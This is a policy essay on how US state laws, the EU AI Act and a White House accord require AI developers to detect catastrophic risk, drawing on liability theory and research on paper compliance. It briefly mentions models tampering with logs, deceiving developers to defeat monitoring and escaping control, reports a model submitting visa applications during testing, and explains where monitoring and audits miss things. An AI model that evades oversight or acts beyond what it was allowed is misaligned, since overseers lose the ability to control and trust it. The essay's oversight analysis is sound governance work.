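# Making AI developers' legal duty to detect risk auditable and enforceable

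## What AI developers must now detect, and who can check

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the largest general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require such companies to look for signs that their models could cause a catastrophe, and to report part of what they find to the state. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. These laws require companies to plan for and manage the risk but let them decide most of the method, an approach scholars call management-based regulation.

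That choice makes the regulator's work harder than measuring emissions from a chimney. Most of the disasters in question have never happened, so a year without one is weak evidence that developers were looking for risks, and the regulator has to judge the search itself.

### The parts of the search

A risk detection process is the set of people, tools and procedures a company uses to look for signs of serious harm from its products or operations and report them to decision-makers. At an AI developer, this process has four main parts.

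Model evaluations test what a model can do. Before a release, and sometimes during training, testers give the model dangerous tasks, such as troubleshooting work on a pathogen or breaking into a practice network, and compare its performance with a threshold the company set beforehand. Developers also use their own models inside the company, often before release, to write code and run experiments with access to real systems. Monitoring covers this internal use, which evaluations miss. Software logs what the model does, a set of rules or a second model scans the logs, and a person reads the alerts.

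Incident intake is the channel for employees, customers and outside researchers to report problems, and the staff who sort those reports. Escalation is the set of rules for which findings must reach executives or the board, how fast, and who may then stop a training run or release. A finding can get dropped at any handover. For example, an engineer may see an alert and close it, or a manager with a launch date to meet may not pass on a worrying test result.

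Each part leaves records (test results, logs, tickets, minutes), which outsiders can use in ways that vary widely in strength. An attestation is a signed statement, by an officer of the company or an outside auditor, that the company meets a legal requirement. Signing it makes it harder for the signer to plead ignorance later. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against a stated standard. The auditor can test a process's design, by checking whether it would achieve its aim if people followed it, and its operation, by checking whether people did follow it over some period and whether it worked.

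A developer might require any alert about a model tampering with its own logs to reach the head of security within 24 hours. An auditor doing the design test reads the rule, checks whether the monitoring software covers every team that uses the model, and asks who is on duty at the weekend. The auditor then does the operating test by sampling perhaps fifty of last year's alerts and tracing who received each one and when. The sample can't include events that the software missed, because they produced no alerts.

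An audit also needs a standard, which under the American state laws is largely a document that the company writes for itself.

### California's template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule for laws that name no start date. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

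These companies must look for "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

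Each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, several of which are in effect about detection: the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the identification of incidents, the internal governance that ensures these processes are carried out, and the risk from internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

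A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, though, so on a plain reading, a company that rarely uses outside assessors could comply by saying that. And since a developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a penalty, a cautious company has a reason to promise little and keep its framework vague.

The law requires four kinds of record. The first is the developer's framework, which is public. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The second is a public transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, in which a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The other two are summaries of risk assessments about internal use and reports of critical safety incidents. Both go confidentially to California's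 Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. In brief, a critical safety incident is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control or theft of a model that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk.

The internal-use summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to a regular view inside the company. A developer must send them every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. They cover "any assessment" of the risk, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter seems to have nothing to send. Whether it has to make assessments at all depends on what it wrote in its framework.

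Incident reporting also depends on what the developer detects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of the discovery. A developer with poor monitoring discovers less and so has to report less.

One provision might reach a company that did not look for problems. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large ones from misleading others about their compliance with their own framework. The California Legislature exempted statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that never checked its internal logs might sincerely believe that its models had caused no trouble,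 but a court could well consider the quality of its search when deciding whether that belief was reasonable. The statute does not settle this question.

Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. The number of violations could therefore matter more than the maximum, but the act has no rule for counting them. A monitoring tool switched off for a year might count as one breach of the framework or hundreds. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

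California's act does not provide for an independent audit, an officer's attestation or an inspection. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives and, from January 2027, will publish anonymised yearly figures. The act does not authorise it to visit a developer, question staff or test a model. The Attorney General can investigate under other laws, but would need some reason to start. A developer that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later case.

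### New York's office and Illinois's auditor

New York and Illinois copied most of this. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a template the three states share. Their definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk are nearly identical, but the states differ in who does the checking.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which already collects yearly cybersecurity certificates from the firms it supervises. Large developers must file a disclosure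 statement naming their owners and contact persons, renew it every two years, and pay proportionate shares of the office's costs. A developer that operates without a current statement, or leaves false information in it uncorrected, risks a fine of $1,000 a day. The fine is trivial for such a company, but the filings and fees give New York a list of the developers it supervises and a budget for supervising them, neither of which SB 53 provides.

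Several small wording changes tighten California's text. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework. It may still ask for a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, but the office has to agree. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, starting either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion, but it can still avoid learning the facts that would start the 72 hours.

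The larger difference is that the New York office can write rules, while California's agency can make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reporting. The New York office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send the office their frameworks. A New York rule on what monitoring records a developer must keep would probably help an investigator more than a higher fine would, and the office could try to write such a rule without new legislation.

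New York's act does not require an audit. One bill in the New York State Senate would add a yearly report by a third-party verifier, who would assess whether the developer complied with its framework, where the framework is too unclear to check, and whether the redactions were lawful. Another Senate bill, introduced by Senator Gounardes, would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The two proposals go well together, because a verifier who can only check whether a developer followed its own framework has little basis for objecting to a weak one.

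Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, with the audit and certain other obligations following on 1 January 2028. The Act's text shows that the most important of those other obligations is the duty to write and follow a framework. From 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. Duties with no date of their own also begin then: incident reports within 72 hours, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, the ban on misleading statements and the protections for employees. The delay to the framework duty may matter little in practice, because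 a developer subject to SB 53 already has a framework, and the Illinois penalty for failing to comply with "its own" framework is not limited to frameworks that Illinois required.

Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. This duty applies from 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Section 10 covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The audit does not directly cover incident reporting (section 15) or whistleblowing (section 20). The auditor can still check incident detection indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and compliance with the framework falls under section 10.

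The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. The Illinois General Assembly did not set up a body to license these auditors or a second check on their work.

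The act lets the auditor see, unredacted, all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may impose security rules, including limits on taking notes, copying and removing documents, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Some of these restrictions are sensible when the documents describe how to steal or misuse a model, but they may also make it hard for an auditor to keep the working papers that others would need to retrace the audit. The clause covers "materials" and does not mention interviews, live access to monitoring systems or running tests on a model, so an auditor who wants any of these will have to argue that they are implied.

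The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain material deviations, describe the method and the information reviewed, and assess in detail the company's internal controls, including whether senior people have the authority to carry them out. The lead auditor signs to certify the results, which makes the report an attestation as well as an audit. The auditor could assess the controls by testing their design. Finding whether the company complied with its framework should require something like an operating test, but the act lets the auditor choose the sample, the period and the measure of success. An auditor could therefore certify the results after only reading a year's worth of policies and meeting minutes and finding them in order.

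The auditor has no deadline for its work, but the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access, but again "with redactions". The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

In both New York and Illinois, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In Illinois, failing to have an audit is also an offence. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are subject to them.

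### Employees as a source of information

None of the three state agencies has an express right to inspect developers on site, so much depends on employees. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

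Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The person who reported gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except anyone the report accuses. This is useful for detection because a later investigator can ask directors about the records they were shown, and they cannot easily claim they had not heard.

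Once an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can order interim relief and award attorney's fees. But the civil penalties for breaches of the framework and reporting rules do not cover retaliation, so enforcement depends on an employee being willing to sue.

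The limits mostly concern who is protected and whom they can tell. An engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else is not a covered employee and has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations. Contractors, who do a good deal of model testing, are not clearly employees. The list of protected recipients omits outside evaluators, even those the developer has hired to assess its models, so a safety researcher who tells such an evaluator more than management wanted has no clear protection under this chapter.

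The Illinois law's internal whistleblower channel follows California's almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts stronger internal reporting among the law's distinctive features. The Illinois General Assembly also added a new protection to the state's older Whistleblower Act, which now forbids any employer to retaliate against "an employee" for disclosing in good faith a violation of the new AI law. This protection is not limited to particular jobs and does not specify who may receive the disclosure. It may apply widely, but it covers only violations, not dangerous practices that break no rule. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

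### Europe's power to test the model

The European Union gives its regulator much more. Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training reaches 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay; and secure the model against theft. The duty to evaluate applies regardless of what the company put in a framework.

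The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance some other way. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model's risks, both largely unredacted. They also commit to independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Their first report of a serious incident is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

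The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing to give access is itself a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of the act.

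European law is weaker on internal use. Its duties attach to models that a provider places on the European market, and it has no equivalent of the regular summaries about internal use that American states require. California's law therefore applies more directly than EU law to a powerful model that a company uses internally for months before any release. Testing a model also differs from testing the developer's detection process. If the Commission found a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, that would be good evidence of a poor search, but a clean result would not show that anyone at the company reads the alerts.

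### The White House accord and the place of federal law

At the federal level, companies have made promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended; an internal team that checks whether monitoring and detection work and whether the company fixes what it finds; an independent external auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

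The accord's risk detection process is better designed than anything in the state laws. It checks whether controls are "working", as an operating test does, and continues until any problem found is fixed. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

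According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is a little strange, since the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would presumably apply.

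The accord could still acquire some legal weight through the state laws. If a developer falsely announces that its auditor found its controls effective, California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies. Companies that say more in public under the accord therefore expose more of their claims to that ban.

The federal AI task force also told developers in October 2026 to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It took this first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

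A voluntary accord cannot override a state statute, but each state's law allows federal rules to replace at least some of its own. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. All three states also let a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or "guidance document" instead of the state's own rules. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting, and the federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent. In Illinois it can apply to the whole act, but the federal standard must then include independent audits of comparable strength. The accord's commitment simply to hire an auditor would have trouble meeting that requirement. A federal rule based on the accord's four layers might meet it, and a federal audit would then replace Illinois's.

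The table sets out what each regime gives the public authority responsible for it.

| Regime and start | What the authority can demand | What it can test | What it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Published framework and transparency reports; internal-use summaries, quarterly or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incident reports within 15 days | No audit or inspection power in the act | Missing documents or reports, misleading statements, breach of own framework: up to $1 million per violation |
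| New York, RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours, an agreed schedule for summaries and a disclosure statement; more if the office makes rules | No audit or inspection power in the act | The same breaches: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
| Illinois, SB 315 (1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | Much the same as New York, plus a redacted copy of the yearly audit report | Compliance with section 10, through an auditor whom the developer hires | The same breaches and failure to have an audit: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
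| EU AI Act, Article 55 (Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026) | Documents and serious-incident reports; frameworks and model reports from signatories of the Code | The model itself, by its own staff or appointed experts | Intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of access: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord (deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027) | Nothing by law; the companies have promised internal teams, auditors and board review | Nothing by law; each company's auditor is to assess its controls | Nothing |

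## Theory: why companies may gain by not looking for risk

AI developers have their own reasons to look for dangers in their models, since a disaster would bring lawsuits, lost customers and probably stricter laws. But prosecutors, plaintiffs and rivals can use what a company learns about itself against it. Making disasters expensive and letting companies decide how hard to look therefore works fairly well for preventing harm, but less well for detecting it.

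### How liability can discourage monitoring

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyzed this problem for crimes that employees commit at work. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, then used that analysis to compare systems of corporate liability. Both papers start from the ordinary American rule of strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongs however careful it was, even if the employees broke company policy.

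Monitoring has two opposite effects on such a company's expected fines, which Arlen and Kraakman call the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect. The deterrent effect lowers the fines, because employees who believe that someone is watching commit fewer wrongs. The liability enhancement effect raises them, because monitoring makes the authorities more likely to learn of the wrongs employees still commit. If the liability enhancement effect is larger, a company that cares about its profits will not monitor at all.

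The authorities learn of these wrongs partly because monitoring leaves records. American investigators can subpoena those records, and a company, unlike a person, cannot withhold them by invoking a right against self-incrimination. Arlen and Kraakman mention the case of the securities firm Princeton Newport. The government first used the firm's own trading records to identify a suspect employee, and later found evidence of alleged wrongdoing by the firm in its documents and its tapes of traders' phone calls.

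In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities catch each wrong with a probability of 1/5. If the fine is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of being caught rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two crimes but raises the company's expected fines by half. A higher fine makes monitoring even less attractive to the company, because the increase in expected fines is F/2.

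When monitoring deters more crime, strict liability encourages some monitoring, but too little. Suppose instead that monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detection only to 1/3. Expected fines now fall from F to two-thirds of F. The textbook fine is the harm from one wrong, h, divided by the chance of detection, so that on average the company pays for the harm it does. With a 1/3 chance of detection, the fine is 3h. Monitoring then saves the company h in fines but saves society 3h by preventing three wrongs. The two savings would match only if the fine were 9h, but the company would then expect to pay three times the harm for every wrong that still occurred. It would spend too much on prevention and produce too little, so no single fine leads the company to choose the right amount of monitoring as well as the right amount of prevention and production.

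Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is a duty-based rule, under which a company pays a penalty only if it failed to monitor properly. If the fine in the original example is set at twice the cost of monitoring, a company that does not monitor expects to pay the whole fine. One that monitors pays only for the monitoring, which costs half as much, so the company monitors. The rule also makes monitoring more believable to employees. A broker can't tell whether anyone listens to the tapes of his calls, but he has more reason to think someone does if his firm would be fined for not listening.

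A drawback of this rule is that somebody has to decide what proper monitoring is. If courts set the standard too low, companies will monitor too little, and uncertainty about the standard can distort their choices even if courts get it right on average. Arlen and Kraakman still prefer a badly specified duty to none, since it produces some monitoring where strict liability may produce none. They add that courts can assess equipment, such as a tape recorder, more easily than human effort. At an AI developer, an outsider can readily establish that the logging software was running, but would find it much harder to show that the person on duty paid attention to the alerts.

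Under a duty alone, a careful company also doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes, which makes dangerous business look cheaper than it is. Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a mixture, which they call a composite regime. Penalties for harm start high and fall if the company monitored, investigated and reported, but they never fall below the harm divided by the chance of detection. The US Sentencing Guidelines for companies, which date from 1991, have roughly this form, although Arlen and Kraakman think they give companies too little reason to monitor and report.

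The fines in the new AI laws are mostly duty-based, which is the right type according to this theory. A developer can be fined for a missing document, a late report or a broken commitment, whether or not anyone was hurt. But under the American state laws, the developer writes much of the duty itself, and the theory gives no reason to expect a company to set its own standard high enough.

### An invented example for an AI developer

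Arlen and Kraakman's argument is about employees who choose to break the law and whom monitoring can deter. AI developers, however, mostly look for dangerous abilities or faults in a model, which exist whether or not anyone tests for them. Looking is useful because the developer can then repair the model before it does harm. The incentive problem still arises, as an example with invented figures shows.

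Suppose a model about to be released has a 20% chance of having a serious problem. Looking for the problem costs the developer $2 million and always finds it if it exists. If the problem is found, delay and repair cost the developer another $50 million. If the developer does not look and the problem exists, it surfaces 10% of the time and then costs the developer $200 million.

| Developer's choice | Cost of looking ($ million) | Expected cost of the problem ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
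|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 2 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 12 |
| Do not look | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4 | 4 |

Not looking for risk is $8 million cheaper. It will also nearly always seem wise in hindsight, because a developer that does not look pays nothing in 98 cases out of 100. In the other two, the manager who skipped the tests may well have changed jobs before the developer has to pay. Arlen and Kraakman make a similar point about large public companies, whose managers bear much of the burden of monitoring but do not directly bear the company's fines. They suggest adding penalties or rewards for individuals.

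Looking for risk may be worthwhile for society even when it is not for the developer. Suppose a problem that surfaces also causes $1 billion of damage that the developer does not pay for. That adds 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million, to the expected cost of not looking. The total expected cost to everyone is then $24 million for not looking and $12 million for looking, but the developer's own expected costs have not changed.

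A penalty can make the company look for risk only if the expected penalty for not looking exceeds $8 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation is too small, even if the company is certain to be caught. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of 10 billion (treating dollars and euros as equal), so a 2.7% chance of being caught would be enough. If the regulator usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 27%.

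The reason for a fine matters as much as its size. If a regulator fined developers $10 million for every serious problem it learned of, including those that developers found and reported themselves, a developer that looks for risk would pay the fine with a probability of 0.2, and one that does not look with a probability of only 0.02. The expected cost would rise to $14 million for the developer that looks and $4.2 million for the one that does not, widening the gap from $8 million to $9.8 million. This is the liability enhancement effect again, and a larger fine would strengthen it.

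The state could also make problems surface more often by protecting whistleblowers, giving outside researchers access to models and having a regulator run its own tests. If a problem the company had not looked for surfaced 30% of the time instead of 10%, not looking would cost $12 million, the same as looking, even without a fine. Where fines are small, these measures may be the cheaper way to get companies to look.

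Even a very large fine can fail to make developers look for risk if the regulator has poor evidence of who looked. Suppose the $300 million fine falls on 5% of the developers that did not look and, by mistake, on 4% of those that did. Looking then reduces a developer's expected fine by only 1% of $300 million, or $3 million, which is well short of the $8 million needed. Better evidence would widen the gap between the two rates, so the same fine would give developers a stronger incentive to look.

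The example also assumes that a search always succeeds, which is too favorable to companies. Suppose the same $2 million search finds only half of the problems. The developer then expects to pay $5 million for the problems it finds and $2 million for those it misses, or $9 million including the search. If the search finds none of them, the expected total is $6 million. So a developer that has to search saves money by searching badly, and a law that requires only that a search take place would not remove that saving.

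Real companies don't know these probabilities, and some executives will want to know about a danger whatever the consequences for them, so the figures don't measure how common deliberate ignorance is. They do show that it doesn't require malice. A regulator should expect it most where looking for risk is likely to delay a valuable product and where the ignorance is unlikely to be discovered.

### What a safe harbour can change

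A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes penalties for a company that finds and reports its own problem. This lowers the expected cost of looking. If a safe harbour cut the cost of a found problem from $50 million to $10 million, looking would cost $2 million + 0.2 × $10 million, or $4 million, the same as not looking. The developer would be indifferent, and a small expected penalty for not looking would make looking the less expensive choice. The two instruments combine well because using one reduces how strong the other needs to be.

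American regulators have often used such rules. By the end of 1996, according to Arlen and Kraakman, at least 18 states had given companies some form of legal privilege for audits of their own environmental compliance. Some also granted immunity for violations that a company detected, disclosed and corrected. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department's antitrust division had announced that they would generally not bring criminal charges against companies that took suitable steps to deter, report and correct wrongdoing.

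Arlen and Kraakman argued that audit privileges did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Their main argument also implies a reason for caution, since a company that can eliminate its liability by reporting wrongdoing has less reason to prevent it. Their composite regime therefore keeps some liability for even the most diligent company. They reject outright payments to companies for similar reasons. A firm rewarded for reporting its employees' wrongdoing might encourage it, then profit from both the wrongdoing and the reward.

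In the example, the $50 million is what delay and repair cost the AI developer, and a state cannot waive those costs. It can waive fines, and it could perhaps stop plaintiffs from using a voluntary report in court or let the developer keep a restricted version of the model in service during the repair. But if most of the cost comes from a rival releasing its model first, a safe harbour will save far less than the $40 million assumed here. A rule requiring every developer to run the same tests before release would reduce that part of the cost more, because rivals would face the same delays.

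A safe harbour should also require companies to fix the problems they find. Suppose that a developer finds a problem and ignores it. The problem still has a 10% chance of surfacing and costing $200 million, an expected loss of $20 million, and the bill will probably be higher because the developer's files now show that it knew. A developer that intends to ignore any problem it finds therefore does better not to look, since the search costs $2 million and prevents nothing. A safe harbour that rewards searching and reporting without requiring a repair could attract companies that have no intention of fixing anything. Companies also have to believe that the safe harbour will protect them, which may be hard because those that report weaknesses in their financial controls seem to be punished more than those that keep quiet.

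### Paper compliance

A developer with a duty to look for risk has another option, which the economic model has so far left out. Suppose it spends $500,000 on a policy, a committee and a monitoring dashboard that nobody reads. Its expected cost is then $4.5 million, compared with $12 million for a real search. If the regulator cannot tell the two apart, the cheaper option protects the developer from the fine just as well. This is paper compliance, which means having the documents and offices a law requires without the conduct the law is meant to produce. Sociologists of law have studied it for decades, mostly in American employment.

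The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying what an employer had to set up to prevent it. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, called these symbolic structures: they signal attention to the law, whether or not they change how managers treat people. For instance, an employer can appoint an anti-discrimination officer with no authority over hiring.

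Edelman's more original claim is that as these structures spread among companies, lawyers and judges come to see them as signs that an employer obeys the law. Judges then infer from their mere presence that the employer did not discriminate. The regulated companies thus end up shaping what the law requires of them, which Edelman called legal endogeneity.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the claim on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions issued in employment discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data and describes the sampling. The researchers searched a legal database for all district and circuit court decisions under five civil rights statutes and found more than 51,000 opinions. They sorted these by date and took every fiftieth, or the next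 suitable case if that one did not decide a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of structure, such as grievance procedures and staff handbooks.

The important measure was deference. The team counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a structure as evidence against discrimination and either never asked whether it was adequate, called it adequate even though the opinion described serious flaws in it, or admitted that it was inadequate and relied on it anyway. The team did not count cases in which the judge looked even minimally at whether the structure worked, so the results, if anything, underestimate deference.

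Edelman and colleagues found that deference grew over time. Krieger and colleagues report that it appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, they found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30% of opinions. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something that nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. The latter finding is more worrying for AI regulation, because it is also hard to observe how seriously a company looked for a rare danger.

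Krieger and colleagues then tested whether deference was associated with case outcomes. Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. With other features of the case held constant, each structure a judge deferred to cut the odds of such a win by about two-thirds, and each structure a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%. Employers therefore benefited nearly as much from an unexamined structure as from one found adequate, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

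These figures do not prove that the policies changed judges' minds. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its grievance procedure to make the opinion look thorough, and a judge who sees a weak case may not bother to examine the procedure. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions cannot settle whether the decision or the judge's view of the policies came first, but they give two reasons to doubt that judges were only justifying decisions they had already made. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also about as strong when employers asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Krieger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which white people and men rated organisations with diversity programmes as fair to minorities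 and women even when the facts indicated otherwise. The experiment makes it more plausible that the policies influenced judges, though its participants were not judges.

*Leopold v. Baccarat* shows how courts defer to company policies in practice. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, here the alleged harasser, and did not promise protection from retaliation. The policy would quickly have failed a test of its design. The court acknowledged the first flaw but still ruled for the company, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

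In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, an employer said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court compared the rule with the employer's conduct and ruled in her favor. It found that the company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there, that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained, and that her promotion would not have broken it. This comparison was close to an operating test, and it required no special expertise, only records of how the company had treated other people.

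Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, extended the criticism beyond employment. Many areas of American law, including environmental, securities, corporate and health care law, reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct, and read much of the research as suggesting that they do not deter it and may largely serve as window-dressing.

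In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls are supposed to govern. Organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information. This is a general argument about how audits develop and doesn't show that any particular audit is uninformative, but it applies directly to an AI auditor who reads minutes and policies and never traces an alert from the software to the person who dealt with it.

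Krawiec seems to disagree with Arlen and Kraakman about whether the law should reward compliance programmes. Much of the disagreement is about what courts and regulators can find out. Arlen and Kraakman's duty works if officials can recognise adequate monitoring, and they say it fails otherwise. Krawiec doubts that existing legal tests separate working programmes from cosmetic ones. If Krawiec is right, a safe harbour for any developer with a risk detection process would reward the $500,000 version as much as the real one, and it would be better to have none until someone could test the process.

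Some formal structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that arrangements with concrete goals that employers had to answer for increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. For AI developers, this suggests that a commitment to investigate 95% of serious alerts within a day is more useful than a commitment to a strong safety culture, because an outsider can check whether the company met the 95% target.

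### When telling companies to plan makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain why lawmakers often have no good alternative to planning requirements, even if companies can satisfy them on paper. A regulator can intervene at three stages of a company's work. It can specify the equipment or steps the company must use (technology-based regulation), set a result the company must achieve, such as a limit on emissions (performance-based regulation), or make the company plan for its own risks (management-based regulation). The AI laws mostly take the third approach.

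Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation can work well when companies differ a lot, which makes a single technical rule clumsy, and when the results that matter to society are hard to measure, which makes a performance standard difficult to enforce. Companies also usually know more than the regulator about their risks and how to control them, and managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

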